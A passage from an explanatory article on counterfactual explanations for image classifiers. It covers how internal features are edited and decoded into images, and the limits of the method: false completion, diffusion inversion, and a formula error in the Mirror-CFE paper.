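# Showing what an image classifier relies on by editing its internal features and decoding them into images

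## Classifiers, internal features and counterfactual images

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which turn the pixels into a list of internal numbers, usually hundreds or thousands, and compute the class from that list. The numbers have no labels, so inspecting them reveals very little about why a picture was assigned to one class rather than another. One way to find out is to change some of the numbers until the class changes, then convert the changed list back into a picture.

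In *Faithful Counterfactual Visual Explanations (FCVE)*, Khan, Tariq and colleagues (2025) started with a handwritten digit that their classifier labelled "7". A second network picked out some of the classifier's internal values that, if altered, would be enough to change the answer to "9". They altered those values and passed the result to a decoder, a network they had trained to rebuild pictures from the classifier's internal values. The decoder produced a 9. Comparing the two pictures should show which strokes separate a 7 from a 9 for this classifier, though this conclusion is less secure than it looks because the second picture comes from the decoder, not the classifier.

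### The feature extractor and the head

The classifiers have two parts, a feature extractor and a head. The feature extractor, F, performs most of the computation, turning an image x into a feature vector z = F(x). The head then computes a score for each class by multiplying each number in z by a weight, summing the products and adding a constant. Each class has its own weights and constant, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) writes the whole head as p = softmax(Wᵀz + b), where W holds the weights and b the constants.

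Each coordinate of z is a unit. In a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, the last convolutional layer consists of filters. Each filter responds to some visual pattern and produces a map of activations, which are high where the pattern occurs and low elsewhere. Average pooling then replaces each map with its mean, and that mean is the unit. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, rebuilt three well-known networks in this form, with 1,024 filters whose maps measured 13 by 13 or 14 by 14. Pooling keeps how strongly a pattern occurs over the whole image but discards where it occurs. For example, a map of four cells with the values 0, 1.6, 0 and 0 has a mean of 0.4, whichever cell holds the 1.6.

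A toy head with three units and two classes shows how the scoring works. The unit names are invented. Real units have no names, and finding out what one responds to is part of the problem.

| Unit | Value for this image | Weight for "7" | Weight for "9" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top bar | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Slanted stem | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Closed loop | 0.4 | −1.0 | 1.5 |

With the constants at zero, "7" scores 2.0 + 1.0 − 0.4 = 2.6 and "9" scores 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 2.0. The classifier therefore labels the image a 7, with a probability of about 65%. Raising the loop unit from 0.4 to 1.0, with everything else unchanged, lowers the score for "7" to 2.0 and raises the score for "9" to 2.9, so the label changes to 9. The two scores are equal when the loop unit is at 0.64.

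The stem unit has the same weight for both classes, so changing it shifts both scores equally and cannot affect the choice between 7 and 9. It is still as active as the top bar unit, so a method that picks features by activity alone can pick ones that have no effect on the decision.

### Counterfactual explanations

The decoded 9 is an attempt at a counterfactual explanation. The standard definition comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which is about explaining automated decisions to the people they affect. In its example, a bank refused a loan to an applicant whose annual income was £30,000, but would have granted it had the income been £45,000. In general, the system returned score p because certain variables had the values v, and would have returned p′ if those variables had had the values v′ and all others had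 stayed the same. An ideal counterfactual explanation changes as little as possible, and so describes what Wachter and colleagues call the "closest possible world" in which the outcome differs.

They find such a world by searching for an input x′ that makes the following sum small:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the classifier, y′ is the desired output and d measures distance from the original input x. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. The choice of d matters a lot because squared differences favour small changes spread over all the variables, whereas absolute differences favour changing only a few, which people find much easier to follow.

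A counterfactual can show that a decision depended on a feature, but not that it didn't. If the counterfactual for an applicant changes the applicant's race, then the decision depended on race. If it leaves race unchanged, the decision may still have depended on race, because a single counterfactual describes only some of the things a decision depends on. In the toy head, raising the loop unit above 0.64 turns the 7 into a 9, but so does lowering the top bar from 2.0 to below 1.25, and a person who sees only the first edit would have no reason to suspect the second. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several different counterfactuals for one decision. They also point out that counterfactuals describe the system and need not be true of the world. A classifier that has learned something silly will have silly counterfactuals, which help anyone checking the classifier find the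 problem.

For images, *ECINN* (2021) adapts the definition of a counterfactual to mean a visualisation of how the input could change so that the predicted class changes, and adds the condition that only meaningful features should differ. For a face without makeup, the lips, cheeks and eyes might change, but the hair and background should not. This condition seems right for a classifier that works as intended, but imposing it in advance is risky because a classifier that detects makeup partly from hairstyle should have counterfactuals in which the hair changes.

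With images, a more basic difficulty is choosing the variables. A loan applicant understands income, but a single pixel means nothing by itself, so "had pixel 4,017 been darker" explains nothing. The methods that edit internal features therefore use the units of the feature vector, or combinations of them, as the variables, and rely on a decoder to show the result as an image. Wachter and colleagues, however, recommended counterfactuals as a way to avoid describing a system's internal state.

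### Why the smallest change to an image is not enough

Searching directly over the pixels easily produces images that flip the decision. The result is usually an adversarial example, an image with changes that people cannot see or cannot interpret. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) made one from a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat. A standard network assigned the altered photograph to "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999, though a person would still see the two animals.

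An adversarial example is a counterfactual by the definition above, and Wachter and colleagues call it a counterfactual "by a different name". They argue that, although the altered image is close to the original, it doesn't represent a possible world because it seems to lie slightly outside the space of real images. The same problem occurs with tabular data. When they ran their search on law school records that coded race as 0 or 1, some of the counterfactual students had a race value of 0.3 or −0.4.

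Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, compare two counterfactual images for a handwritten 8 that their network had misread as a 3. A method that looks for the smallest edit made changes no person could detect. Their own method added a visible stroke that completes the 8. The network classed both edited images as an 8, but only the second is useful to a reader as an explanation.

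Using a decoder does not prevent adversarial examples. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained theirs with a penalty for differing from the original image, it in effect learned to make them, producing images that looked like the original but that the classifier assigned to the target class. Researchers disagree about whether such changes are noise or a sign of something the classifier uses.

### Heat maps and shortcuts

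People mostly want these pictures because a classifier can be accurate for the wrong reasons. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) examines a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. Its accuracy averaged 96.4% across groups of images with and without rail tracks, yet adding or removing a view down a receding track could change its prediction.

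Test accuracy often fails to reveal a classifier's reliance on shortcuts, because test images tend to have the same quirks as training images. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this under controlled conditions in *Invisible Shortcuts*. They recompressed the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, using 22 different JPEG settings, and tied each class to one setting with a probability that they varied. Networks trained with a strong tie were worse at classifying the original test images. On test images with the same tie, accuracy rose as the tie strengthened, so an evaluator who had only those images would have missed the decline. The compression traces are also largely invisible to people, so even a perfect decoder could not make every shortcut visible.

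The older tool for finding shortcuts is the heat map, which colours the regions of an image that contributed most to a class. Zhou and colleagues obtain theirs from the head with almost no extra computation. They multiply each filter's whole map by the filter's weight for the class and add the results, without averaging each map first. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues, extends the idea to networks with a more complicated head.

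Heat maps can reveal shortcuts. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. Its accuracy on their test images was 82%, and the heat maps highlighted faces and hair. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set without changing the totals, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

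The map in that case showed only a location, which the researchers had to interpret themselves. It could not have shown whether hair length, makeup or jaw shape mattered, since all of these are in the same area. *Explaining in Style* (2021), by Oran Lang and colleagues, states more generally that heat maps handle size and colour badly, and that they show where a change would affect the classification but not what the change should be. A bright patch over a cat's eye could mean that the classifier relies on large pupils or on small ones.

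Some properties of an image have no specific location. For example, pathologists stain tissue before they photograph it, and the stain tints the whole picture. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) used counterfactual images to test whether a classifier for a genetic marker in bowel cancer responded to the stain or to the structure of the tissue, and found that structure accounted for most of the effect.

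Even where location is informative, adding the contributions of all features into one heat map can mislead. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes an image of a dog whose heat map is brightest at the eye, although the fur contributed more to the answer "dog". The fur's contribution was spread over a large area, while the eye's was concentrated in a small one.

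### Choosing, editing and decoding

Kenny and Keane described an early version of the procedure that the later methods share, which is to choose features, edit them and decode the edited vector into an image. They identify features of the image that would be unusual for the target class, change them to values normal for that class, and use an image generator to show the result.

The choice of which features to edit determines much of a method's answer about what the classifier relies on. As the toy head shows, different edits can flip the same decision. A method may select single units, groups of filters or directions (fixed combinations of units), and each selection leads to a different picture. Selecting features does not establish whether the classifier depends on them across many images, or whether they correspond to anything a person could name.

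Editing replaces z with a new vector z′. Checking the effect only requires running the head on z′ and seeing whether the winning class changes. If it does, the edit has achieved a flip in feature space. This result is exact for the head, but it doesn't guarantee that any real photograph has the feature vector z′. Setting the loop unit in the toy example to 50 would give a very confident 9, but no handwriting would ever produce that value.

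A decoder D then computes an image x′ = D(z′), which allows two further tests. The first is to give x′ to the whole classifier, starting from the pixels. If the predicted class still differs from the original, the result is a flip after decoding. This test can fail even when the edit flipped the class in feature space, because the decoder may render the edit too weakly or not at all. Khan and colleagues scored their decoded digits for closeness to the original and for realism, neither of which depends on the classifier's decision.

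Bender and colleagues add the second test. They recompute the features from the decoded image and check that the intended feature moved in the intended direction. An image that passes both tests is a verified flip, and rail tracks were listed as a suspect feature on the basis of 40 verified flips. The second test excludes cases in which the decision changed but the intended feature did not change or moved in the wrong direction. It does not show that only the intended feature changed. For example, a decoder trained on handwriting in which closed loops usually come with curved stems may well draw a curved stem whenever an edit adds a loop. Both tests would then pass regardless of which stroke had changed the decision.

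## What a decoder can and cannot show about a feature vector

Feature inversion means recovering an image from its feature vector. For an ordinary classifier the result is rarely exact, because the feature extractor discards information. Average pooling, for instance, discards position. Many different images therefore have almost the same vector, and a decoder has to pick one of them or blend several. How it does so depends on its design and training data, not on the classifier, so readers of a decoded image have to work out which parts the feature vector determined and which the decoder supplied.

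The next section describes methods that reduce the information loss with invertible networks, or with skip connections that give the decoder information from earlier layers. In this section, the decoder has only the features and, in some designs, a leftover code.

### From searching over pixels to training a decoder

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, inverted features without a decoder. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to make this sum small:

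‖F(x) − z₀‖² + λR(x)

Here z₀ is the feature vector to invert, and F(x) is the same layer's output for the current image x. R penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which make an image look unnatural, and λ is the weight of that penalty.

They applied the method to every layer of a close copy of AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012. Images recovered from the convolutional layers were photographically faithful, though fuzzier with depth. Images from the deepest layers contained recognisable parts in the wrong arrangement. For example, a photograph of a flamingo produced images of several flamingos, or pieces of flamingo, at different positions and sizes. All these recovered images produced nearly the same features in the network as the original photographs.

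The remaining error was lowest at the last layer, at 8.5% of the typical distance between the features of two photographs. Because the error compares features rather than images, this low value only shows that images matching the last layer are easy to find. With a much weaker penalty, the search still matched the features accurately, but the images barely resembled anything natural. Much of an inverted image's natural look therefore comes from the penalty.

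In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) replaced the pixel search with a trained decoder. For each AlexNet layer, they trained a separate network to predict ImageNet photographs from that layer's output, minimizing the squared difference between predicted and actual pixels. Decoding a new vector then took about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for the search. The best possible prediction under squared error is the average of all natural images that could have produced the vector, weighted by how common they are, so details that the vector does not determine come out blurred.

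Their images from the deepest layers, including the final class scores, were blurry but kept the colours and rough positions of objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi's images from the same depth kept neither, probably because the two methods minimise different errors. The pixel search can return any image whose features match closely enough, whereas a trained decoder can use small differences in the features that happen to correlate with colour.

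One experiment supports this explanation. Dosovitskiy and Brox made green and blue versions of a photograph of a red apple, and found that the decoder could recover the colour from the class scores alone. Few apples are blue, so the decoder could not have relied on the typical colour of apples. Most of the colour information came from the small scores of classes outside the top five, which had little to do with the winning class. The experiment also showed that colour can affect classification, but the evidence for that came from the network's predictions, not the decoded pictures.

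They also replaced the values of all active units in AlexNet's last layer before the head with a single constant, and the decoded images hardly changed. The decoder relied mostly on which units were active, not on how active they were. With such a decoder, raising the value of an already active unit could flip the head's decision but barely change the decoded image.

### Information loss and false completion

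Suppose a feature extractor gives red patches and green patches the same feature vector, and 70% of the patches in the training data are red. Let a be the share of red in the decoder's output colour, where a = 1 is pure red and a = 0 is pure green.

- A decoder trained on squared error minimises 0.7(1 − a)² + 0.3a². The minimum is at a = 0.7, so it paints a mixture that matches no patch in the data.
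- A decoder trained on absolute error minimises 0.7(1 − a) + 0.3a, which equals 0.7 − 0.4a. The minimum is at a = 1, so it paints every patch pure red.
- A decoder that samples from the possible images paints red 70% of the time and green 30% of the time.

Each decoder does as well as it can by its own standard. But the classifier cannot use colour, because the two vectors are identical, so none of the pictures is evidence that it does. The pure red output is probably the most misleading, since it looks like a definite finding and repeating the decoding gives the same result.

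False completion occurs when a decoder adds a property because it usually accompanies something the vector does encode. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed this clearly with histograms of oriented gradients, an older set of hand-designed features that record the directions of edges. They computed these features from greyscale versions of the photographs, so the features contained no colour. The decoder still gave grass, trees, sea and sky their usual colours, which were often correct. It left some areas grey, such as people, and occasionally produced a wrong colour.

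False completion in a counterfactual image can be mistaken for evidence of what the classifier relies on. Suppose 90% of the blond faces in the training data wear makeup, and an edit changes a feature that encodes only hair colour. If nothing else in the decoder's input settles whether the face wears makeup, a sampling decoder will add makeup to about 90% of its blond faces. Someone comparing the images before and after the edit would see both the hair and the makeup change, and could easily conclude that the classifier relies on both.

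Like the curved stem in the previous section, the added makeup could pass both tests of the decoded image. One remedy, in principle, is to train the decoder on data in which makeup is equally common for every hair colour. But somebody would have to suspect makeup beforehand, and counterfactual images are supposed to reveal features nobody suspected.

### Checking feature edits against known pixel edits

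Usually nobody knows what image an edited feature vector should decode to. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by changing the pixels first and then looking for the matching changes to the features.

They studied image encoders, which are general-purpose feature extractors not tied to one set of classes. They mainly compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, which have the same architecture. SigLIP was trained only to match images with texts, while SigLIP2's training added writing captions, filling in hidden parts of an image and learning from its own outputs. For each encoder, they froze the weights and trained a decoder on 115,000 photographs to minimize squared pixel error. They then scored how similar each decoded image was to its original, using SigLIP2 and CLIP, another encoder trained on images and texts.

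SigLIP2's features gave better reconstructions than SigLIP's at all four image sizes, from 224 to 512 pixels on a side. Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute this to the training tasks. That seems plausible, but SigLIP2 was also trained on multilingual data, while SigLIP was trained only on English. They extended the comparison to five CLIP-type encoders, SAM (which outlines objects), DINOv2 (which learned from images without captions), and two versions of InternViT (an encoder built for use with language models). Larger input images and training on image-based tasks were again associated with better reconstructions.

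These encoders lose far less information about the image than a classifier does when it pools its features into one vector. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, most of them produce a grid of 14 by 14 vectors with 768 numbers each, or 150,528 numbers in total, exactly as many as the image has colour values. A good reconstruction from such a grid is weak evidence of what information would remain if a classifier averaged the grid into one vector of 768 numbers.

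For the first edit, they swapped the red and blue channels of 1,024 photographs and computed the features before and after the swap. They then looked for a single matrix Q that turns each vector f in the grid into the corresponding vector f* of the swapped image, Qf ≈ f*. They imposed two conditions:

QᵀQ = I and QQ = I

The first condition makes Q orthogonal, so it preserves lengths and angles. The second makes Q its own inverse, since swapping two channels twice restores the image. A matrix that meets both conditions leaves some directions unchanged and reverses every direction perpendicular to them. For example, if a pixel has 200 units of red and 20 of blue, swapping the two channels leaves their sum at 220 and changes red minus blue from 180 to −180.

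On new photographs, applying Q to the features and decoding them gave nearly the same picture as swapping the channels first, then encoding and decoding the result. This test is much stronger than looking at an edited image alone, because the same decoder produced both pictures, so its distortions affected them equally, and it had never trained on swapped images. Q also worked without the conditions placed on it. It still mostly preserved or reversed directions, which suggests that this pattern belongs to the features and was not just an effect of the conditions.

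A second matrix reduced the amount of blue. After twelve applications, the decoded images looked almost the same as photographs with the blue channel set to zero. Allakhverdov and colleagues conclude that edits to colour channels correspond to orthogonal operations, but this matrix is not orthogonal, because it shrinks some directions. It would be safer to call both edits linear.

They also fitted a matrix that turns the features of greyscale photographs into the features of the colour originals. It coloured skin, grass, trees and sky reliably, but did less well on objects whose colour varies. They take this as a sign that the geometry of the features encodes knowledge about the world. The matrix is also filling in the usual colour for each kind of object, which the greyscale features need not have contained.

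The study shows that a decoder can display some feature edits accurately. It does not test whether anything depends on the edited features, because it involves no classification decision.

### Diffusion decoders on a frozen encoder

Most recent decoders are diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from it in many steps. Bender and colleagues describe the standard training. It takes an image x, draws random noise ε and mixes the two:

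x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t is close to 1 for small t, where the image is almost clean, and close to 0 at the last step T, where almost only noise remains. The decoder receives the noisy image, the step t and the feature vector F(x), and learns to predict the noise. Its training minimises the average of

‖ε_θ(x_t, t, F(x)) − ε‖²

where ε_θ is the decoder's prediction. Only the decoder's weights change. Earlier diffusion autoencoders trained the encoder together with the decoder, so the encoder could learn to store whatever the decoder needed. With a frozen encoder, an edit changes numbers that the encoder would have computed anyway.

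The features that a decoder renders need not be the ones the classifier uses. In the freight-car example from the previous section, the decoder renders CLIP features, while the classifier uses features from another encoder, DINOv3. The picture therefore shows a change to a CLIP vector, and only a test on the classifier can show whether that change affects the decision.

Although the decoder is trained with squared error, its finished images are not averages. In the patch example, its best guess at the first step is still the mixture with 70% red. Removing a little of the noise moves the image slightly towards one colour, the next guess is closer to that colour, and the final patch is fully red or fully green. Over many starting noises, about 70% of the patches come out red.

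Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, used this randomness to study what a vector encodes by decoding the same vector several times and comparing the results. They took properties shared by all the samples to be encoded in the vector, and properties that varied not to be. When the vector came from a network trained on class labels, the background and the style of the object varied considerably between samples. The samples had much more in common when the vector came from a self-supervised network, which learns without labels.

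The rule can fail for properties that rarely vary in the training data. In the patch example, seven samples would all be red only about 8% of the time, so variation among them would usually show that the vector does not encode colour. If 99% of the patches were red, however, seven samples would all be red about 93% of the time, and the rule would wrongly imply that colour is encoded. Bordes and colleagues also used a check without this weakness: they changed the input photograph and looked at whether the samples changed too. The samples changed with object size, background colour and conversion to greyscale, but those from the self-supervised networks did not change with vertical shifts.

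They also decoded the features of adversarial examples. After a small perturbation to a photograph of a dog, the vector from the label-trained network decoded into a lion, although a person would still have seen a dog in the perturbed photograph. The decoder produced a realistic image that matched those features, so a convincing picture does not prove that the change in features came from, or corresponds to, a visible change in the input.

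Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, built diffusion decoders for three ImageNet classifiers. ResNet50 is an older convolutional network, ConvNeXt is a newer one, and SwinV2 is a transformer, which uses attention to relate different parts of the image. For each classifier, they trained one decoder on the feature maps just before pooling and another on the pooled vector. They then decoded the unedited features of 10,000 photographs and ran the classifier on the decoded images. The table shows how often the classifier's top class matched its top class for the original photograph.

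| Classifier | Decoded from feature maps | Decoded from the pooled vector |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 23% |

The figures in the right-hand column are low because the decoders failed to produce images with the requested vector. Information lost in pooling cannot explain them, since the head computes the class from the pooled vector, and any image that reproduced that vector exactly would get the same class. Better decoders for pooled vectors may well be possible. Bordes and colleagues' samples usually had vectors close to the requested one, although their results were clearly worse for the label-trained network than for the self-supervised ones.

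Counterfactual images therefore require decoding the unedited vector too. If the classifier's prediction changes for 78% of images decoded from unedited vectors, a changed prediction after an edit is almost no evidence that the edit caused it. The problem is smaller with feature maps, but even SwinV2's top class changed for 19% of the photographs.

Images decoded from one classifier's feature maps also transferred well to the others. ResNet50's top class matched its top class for the original image in 77% of the images decoded from SwinV2's features, a higher share than for images decoded from its own. The decoded images therefore contain content that several networks recognise, rather than patterns that fool only one. This also means that much of what they show is not specific to the classifier under study.

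To display an edit, Neukirch and colleagues reduce one component of the feature maps to a quarter of its strength, then decode the original and edited maps from the same random noise. They repeat this with five noise samples and take the median difference at each pixel. For ConvNeXt's features of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, three components corresponded roughly to the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches. Using the same noise removes random differences between the two pictures but not false completion, because a decoder that adds makeup whenever it generates blond hair will still do so.

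They found that weakening a component worked better than strengthening it. They guess that strengthening can produce values larger than any the decoder was trained on. They also note that the method lacks a way to detect edited feature maps that lie outside the range the decoder can handle.

### The leftover code and how to obtain it

A diffusion decoder that starts from fresh noise produces a new image with the requested features. But an explanation of the classifier's decision about one photograph should keep the pose, background and other details the same. The decoder's noise can encode whichever of these details the vector leaves out. Bender and colleagues first find the noise that regenerates the photograph from its original vector z, then decode that noise with the edited vector z′. They point out that nothing guarantees that the vector and the noise encode separate information.

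One way to find the noise is to use DDIM, a sampling method that *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) introduced to make generation faster. Its deterministic form adds no new noise during sampling, so the starting noise uniquely determines the image. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) counts this among the method's key advantages. For a conditional decoder, this holds as long as the feature vector stays the same.

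DDIM inversion runs the steps in reverse, from the photograph to the noise. With u_t = x_t/√ᾱ_t and s_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t, one step towards the noise is

u_{t+1} = u_t + (s_{t+1} − s_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t, z)

The step back starts from x_{t+1}, where the decoder's noise prediction is slightly different, so it doesn't subtract exactly the amount that was added and misses the starting point by a little. Song and colleagues reported very low reconstruction errors. Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli (2023) point out in *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space* that the inversion becomes accurate only with many steps, for example 1,000. Bender and colleagues use 20, and their images come out smoothed, with less fine detail.

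Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues' alternative builds on DDPM, the original sampling method, which adds some noise at every step. The code then consists of the starting noise and one noise map for each step. They create noisy versions of the photograph at all the noise levels, drawing the noise for each level independently. For each step, they then compute the noise map that leads from one version to the next:

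n_t = (x_{t−1} − μ_t(x_t, z)) / σ_t

Here μ_t is the decoder's prediction for the next, slightly cleaner image, and σ_t is the amount of noise that the method adds at that step. To apply an edit, the decoder replays the stored maps with the edited vector:

x_{t−1} = μ_t(x_t, z′) + σ_t n_t

If z′ equals z, the two formulas cancel and the decoder reproduces the photograph exactly, apart from rounding error. They cancel for any μ_t, so even an untrained decoder would do this. A perfect reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the decoder uses the feature vector.

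The independent draws make the code "edit-friendly". In ordinary sampling, neighbouring noisy images are very similar. Independent draws put them further apart, so the noise maps have to be larger and carry more of the photograph's structure. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues showed the difference by changing the text given to a text-controlled generator while keeping the noise maps fixed. The image's layout changed with the ordinary maps but stayed largely the same with theirs. Because the draws are random, repeating the inversion gives different codes and different versions of the edited image. Comparing these versions is an easy way to see which details of an edit are stable.

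Bender and colleagues compared the two inversions using one run of each. On photographs of faces, the edit-friendly method flipped the classifier's prediction in 53.0% of attempts and DDIM inversion in 44.5%. On simple synthetic images of squares, DDIM inversion had the higher rate, at 55.2% against 50.5%. They suggest that the smoothing does little harm in small, simple images.

A code that preserves the photograph well can also suppress the edit. In Bender and colleagues' ImageNet decoder, the code at full strength contains nearly enough information to produce the image on its own, so the decoder largely ignores changes to the feature vector. Starting from a less noisy image or replacing the noise maps with fresh ones gives the vector more influence, but Bender and colleagues note that this also makes the result less faithful to the photograph. They also compute the decoder's output with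 and without the feature vector, and double the difference. The size of the visible change therefore depends partly on this multiplier, so it is a poor guide to how strongly the classifier relies on the feature.

The strength of the code also affects false completion. If the original face has no makeup, a strong code will tend to keep it that way when the hair turns blond. With a weak code, whether the decoder adds makeup depends on how often blond faces wore it in the decoder's training data.

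## Moving a feature vector across the decision boundary

With a linear head, a formula gives the smallest edit to the feature vector that flips the decision, so no search is needed.

### The shortest edit

Let s be the class that the classifier currently predicts and t the class to reach. Subtract the weights and constant of s from those of t, and call the results w and b. The margin is

m = wᵀz + b

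The margin is the score of class t minus the score of class s, so it is negative when s scores higher and positive when t does. The vectors with a margin of zero form the decision boundary between the two classes. This boundary is flat, and with three units it is a plane.

An edit Δ reaches the boundary if it adds −m to the margin, that is, if wᵀΔ = −m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, wᵀΔ is at most ‖w‖ · ‖Δ‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. No edit shorter than |m|/‖w‖ can therefore reach the boundary, and an edit of exactly that length reaches it only by moving straight along w:

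Δ = −m · w / ‖w‖²

Suppose z = (2, 1, 0), w = (−2, 1, 2) and b = 0. The margin is −4 + 1 + 0 = −3, and the length of w is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The shortest edit is 3w/9, or (−0.67, 0.33, 0.67). The table compares this edit with three that each change a single unit. All four end exactly on the boundary, so going slightly further in the same direction flips the decision.

| Edit | Edited vector | Length | Sum of absolute changes |
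|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest edit | (1.33, 1.33, 0.67) | 1 | 1.67 |
| First unit only, −1.5 | (0.5, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second unit only, +3 | (2, 4, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Third unit only, +1.5 | (2, 1, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The edit with the shortest Euclidean length changes every unit a little. If we instead add up the absolute changes, changing only the first or only the third unit gives a smaller total. Wachter and colleagues found the same contrast between squared and absolute differences. In a real network with hundreds or thousands of units, the shortest edit usually changes nearly all of them. This edit follows a single direction, which may mix many visible properties. Researchers learn dictionaries of directions to try to separate these properties.

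Changing a single unit may not be enough to flip the decision if the unit stays within its normal range. Suppose the third unit never exceeds 1.2 on real photographs. Raising it to 1.2 adds 2.4 to the margin, but the margin is still −0.6, so the decision doesn't change. In general, a single unit can flip the decision only if its weight difference multiplied by its remaining range is larger than the size of the margin. Failing to flip the decision with one unit is therefore poor evidence that the classifier ignores that unit.

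A limit matters much less when the edit can use several units. Even if the third unit could rise only to 0.5, the vector (1.2, 1.4, 0.5) would lie on the boundary, at a distance of 1.02 instead of 1. But the formula does not include limits, and in many convolutional networks the units cannot be negative. If the example had a fourth unit with a value of 0 and a weight difference of −1, the shortest edit would set it to −0.3, which no photograph could produce.

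What counts as short also depends on how the units are scaled. Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, give a formula for reaching any requested margin δ along any direction v that changes the margin:

z′ = z + v · (δ − wᵀz − b) / (wᵀv)

Setting v = w and δ = 0 gives the shortest edit that produces an exact tie. The paper also tests a version that multiplies each entry of w by the variance of its unit, so that units that vary widely between images move further. If the second unit had a variance of 4 and the others a variance of 1, the edited vector would be (1.5, 2, 0.5). This edit also produces an exact tie, and the head does not determine which of the two is the right explanation.

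With more than two classes, a tie between s and t may not be enough, because a third class can score higher than both. Suppose the score of s is the first unit, and the score of t is minus the first unit, plus the second, plus twice the third. These scores give the same w as before. Let the score of a third class be the second unit plus half the third. At the start, s scores 2, the third class scores 1 and t scores −1. At the boundary between s and t, both score 1.33, but the third class scores 1.67.

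### Mirror-CFE and its position formula

Chowdhury and colleagues built their method, Mirror-CFE, on this geometry. They treat the decision boundary as a mirror. The nearest point on it is the projection of z, and going the same distance again leads to the reflection, where the margin has the same size but the opposite sign. A step factor k sets the position along this line, from 0 at the original vector through 0.5 at the projection to 1 at the reflection. The correct formula is

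z_k = z − 2k · m · w / ‖w‖²

and the margin at z_k is (1 − 2k)m. In the example, the reflection is (0.67, 1.67, 1.33), with a margin of +3. If s and t are the only classes, the probability of t rises from about 5% to 95% on the way there. Decoding many values of k produces an animation of the change. Images from before the midpoint, where the class is still the same, are called semi-factual explanations.

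The formula printed in the paper is different:

z_k = z − 2k · m · w / ‖w‖

The printed formula divides by the length of w only once. That turns w into a direction of length one, but a second division is needed to convert the margin from a difference in scores into a distance. In the example, the printed formula gives (0, 2, 2) at k = 0.5, where the margin is 6 instead of 0. The feature vector crosses the boundary at k = 1/6 instead of k = 0.5. If the length of w were less than 0.5, the vector would not reach the boundary even at k = 1.

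The supplement repeats the formula with the same omission. The accompanying text correctly describes k = 0.5 as the closest point with equal probabilities and k = 1 as the point where the two probabilities have swapped, so the error may be only in the notation. The reported measurements compare each decoded image with z_k and would look equally good if z_k were in the wrong place, so they cannot show which version of the formula the experiments used.

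For more than two classes, Chowdhury and colleagues use the formula only to start a numerical search for a vector at which s and t have swapped scores and all other scores are unchanged. The search would therefore correct a bad starting point. Class t must have the highest score at the end of the path to that vector, although a third class can still have the highest score partway along it.

### Training the Mirror-CFE decoder

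The decoder needs edited feature maps as well as the edited vector, so Chowdhury and colleagues add the change in each unit to every cell of its map. The earlier map, with the values 0, 1.6, 0 and 0, has a mean of 0.4. Raising the mean to 1.0 gives 0.6, 2.2, 0.6 and 0.6, so a unit that was active in one cell is now partly active in the other three. Lowering the mean to 0.1 would make three cells negative. The head's scores are right in both cases, but they do not determine where in the picture the change should appear.

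The classifier stays frozen while the decoder G learns to minimise a weighted sum of five losses:

- The classification loss compares the class probabilities of the decoded image with those that the head computes from z_k. It is zero only if all the probabilities match, so flipping the decision is not enough.
- The adversarial loss comes from a second network that learns to tell decoded images from photographs, and it rewards G for images that this network mistakes for photographs. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with adversarial examples.
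- The reconstruction loss, |x − G(F(x))|, is the pixel difference between a photograph and its decoded, unedited features.
- The feature reconstruction loss, ‖z_k − F(G(z_k))‖, re-encodes the decoded image and measures how far its features are from the requested ones.
- The triangulation loss controls how much the decoded image differs from the original.

The classification and feature losses train the decoder G to pass the two tests for a verified flip, so passing them is weaker evidence than it would be for a decoder trained without these losses. G can learn to produce any pixel pattern that moves the features as requested, including patterns people cannot see.

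The triangulation loss is meant to prevent this. It replaces the usual penalty for differing from the original, which had led the decoder to make adversarial examples. For a counterfactual image x_k and a real image x_t of the target class, it asks for roughly equal ratios of distances in pixels and in features:

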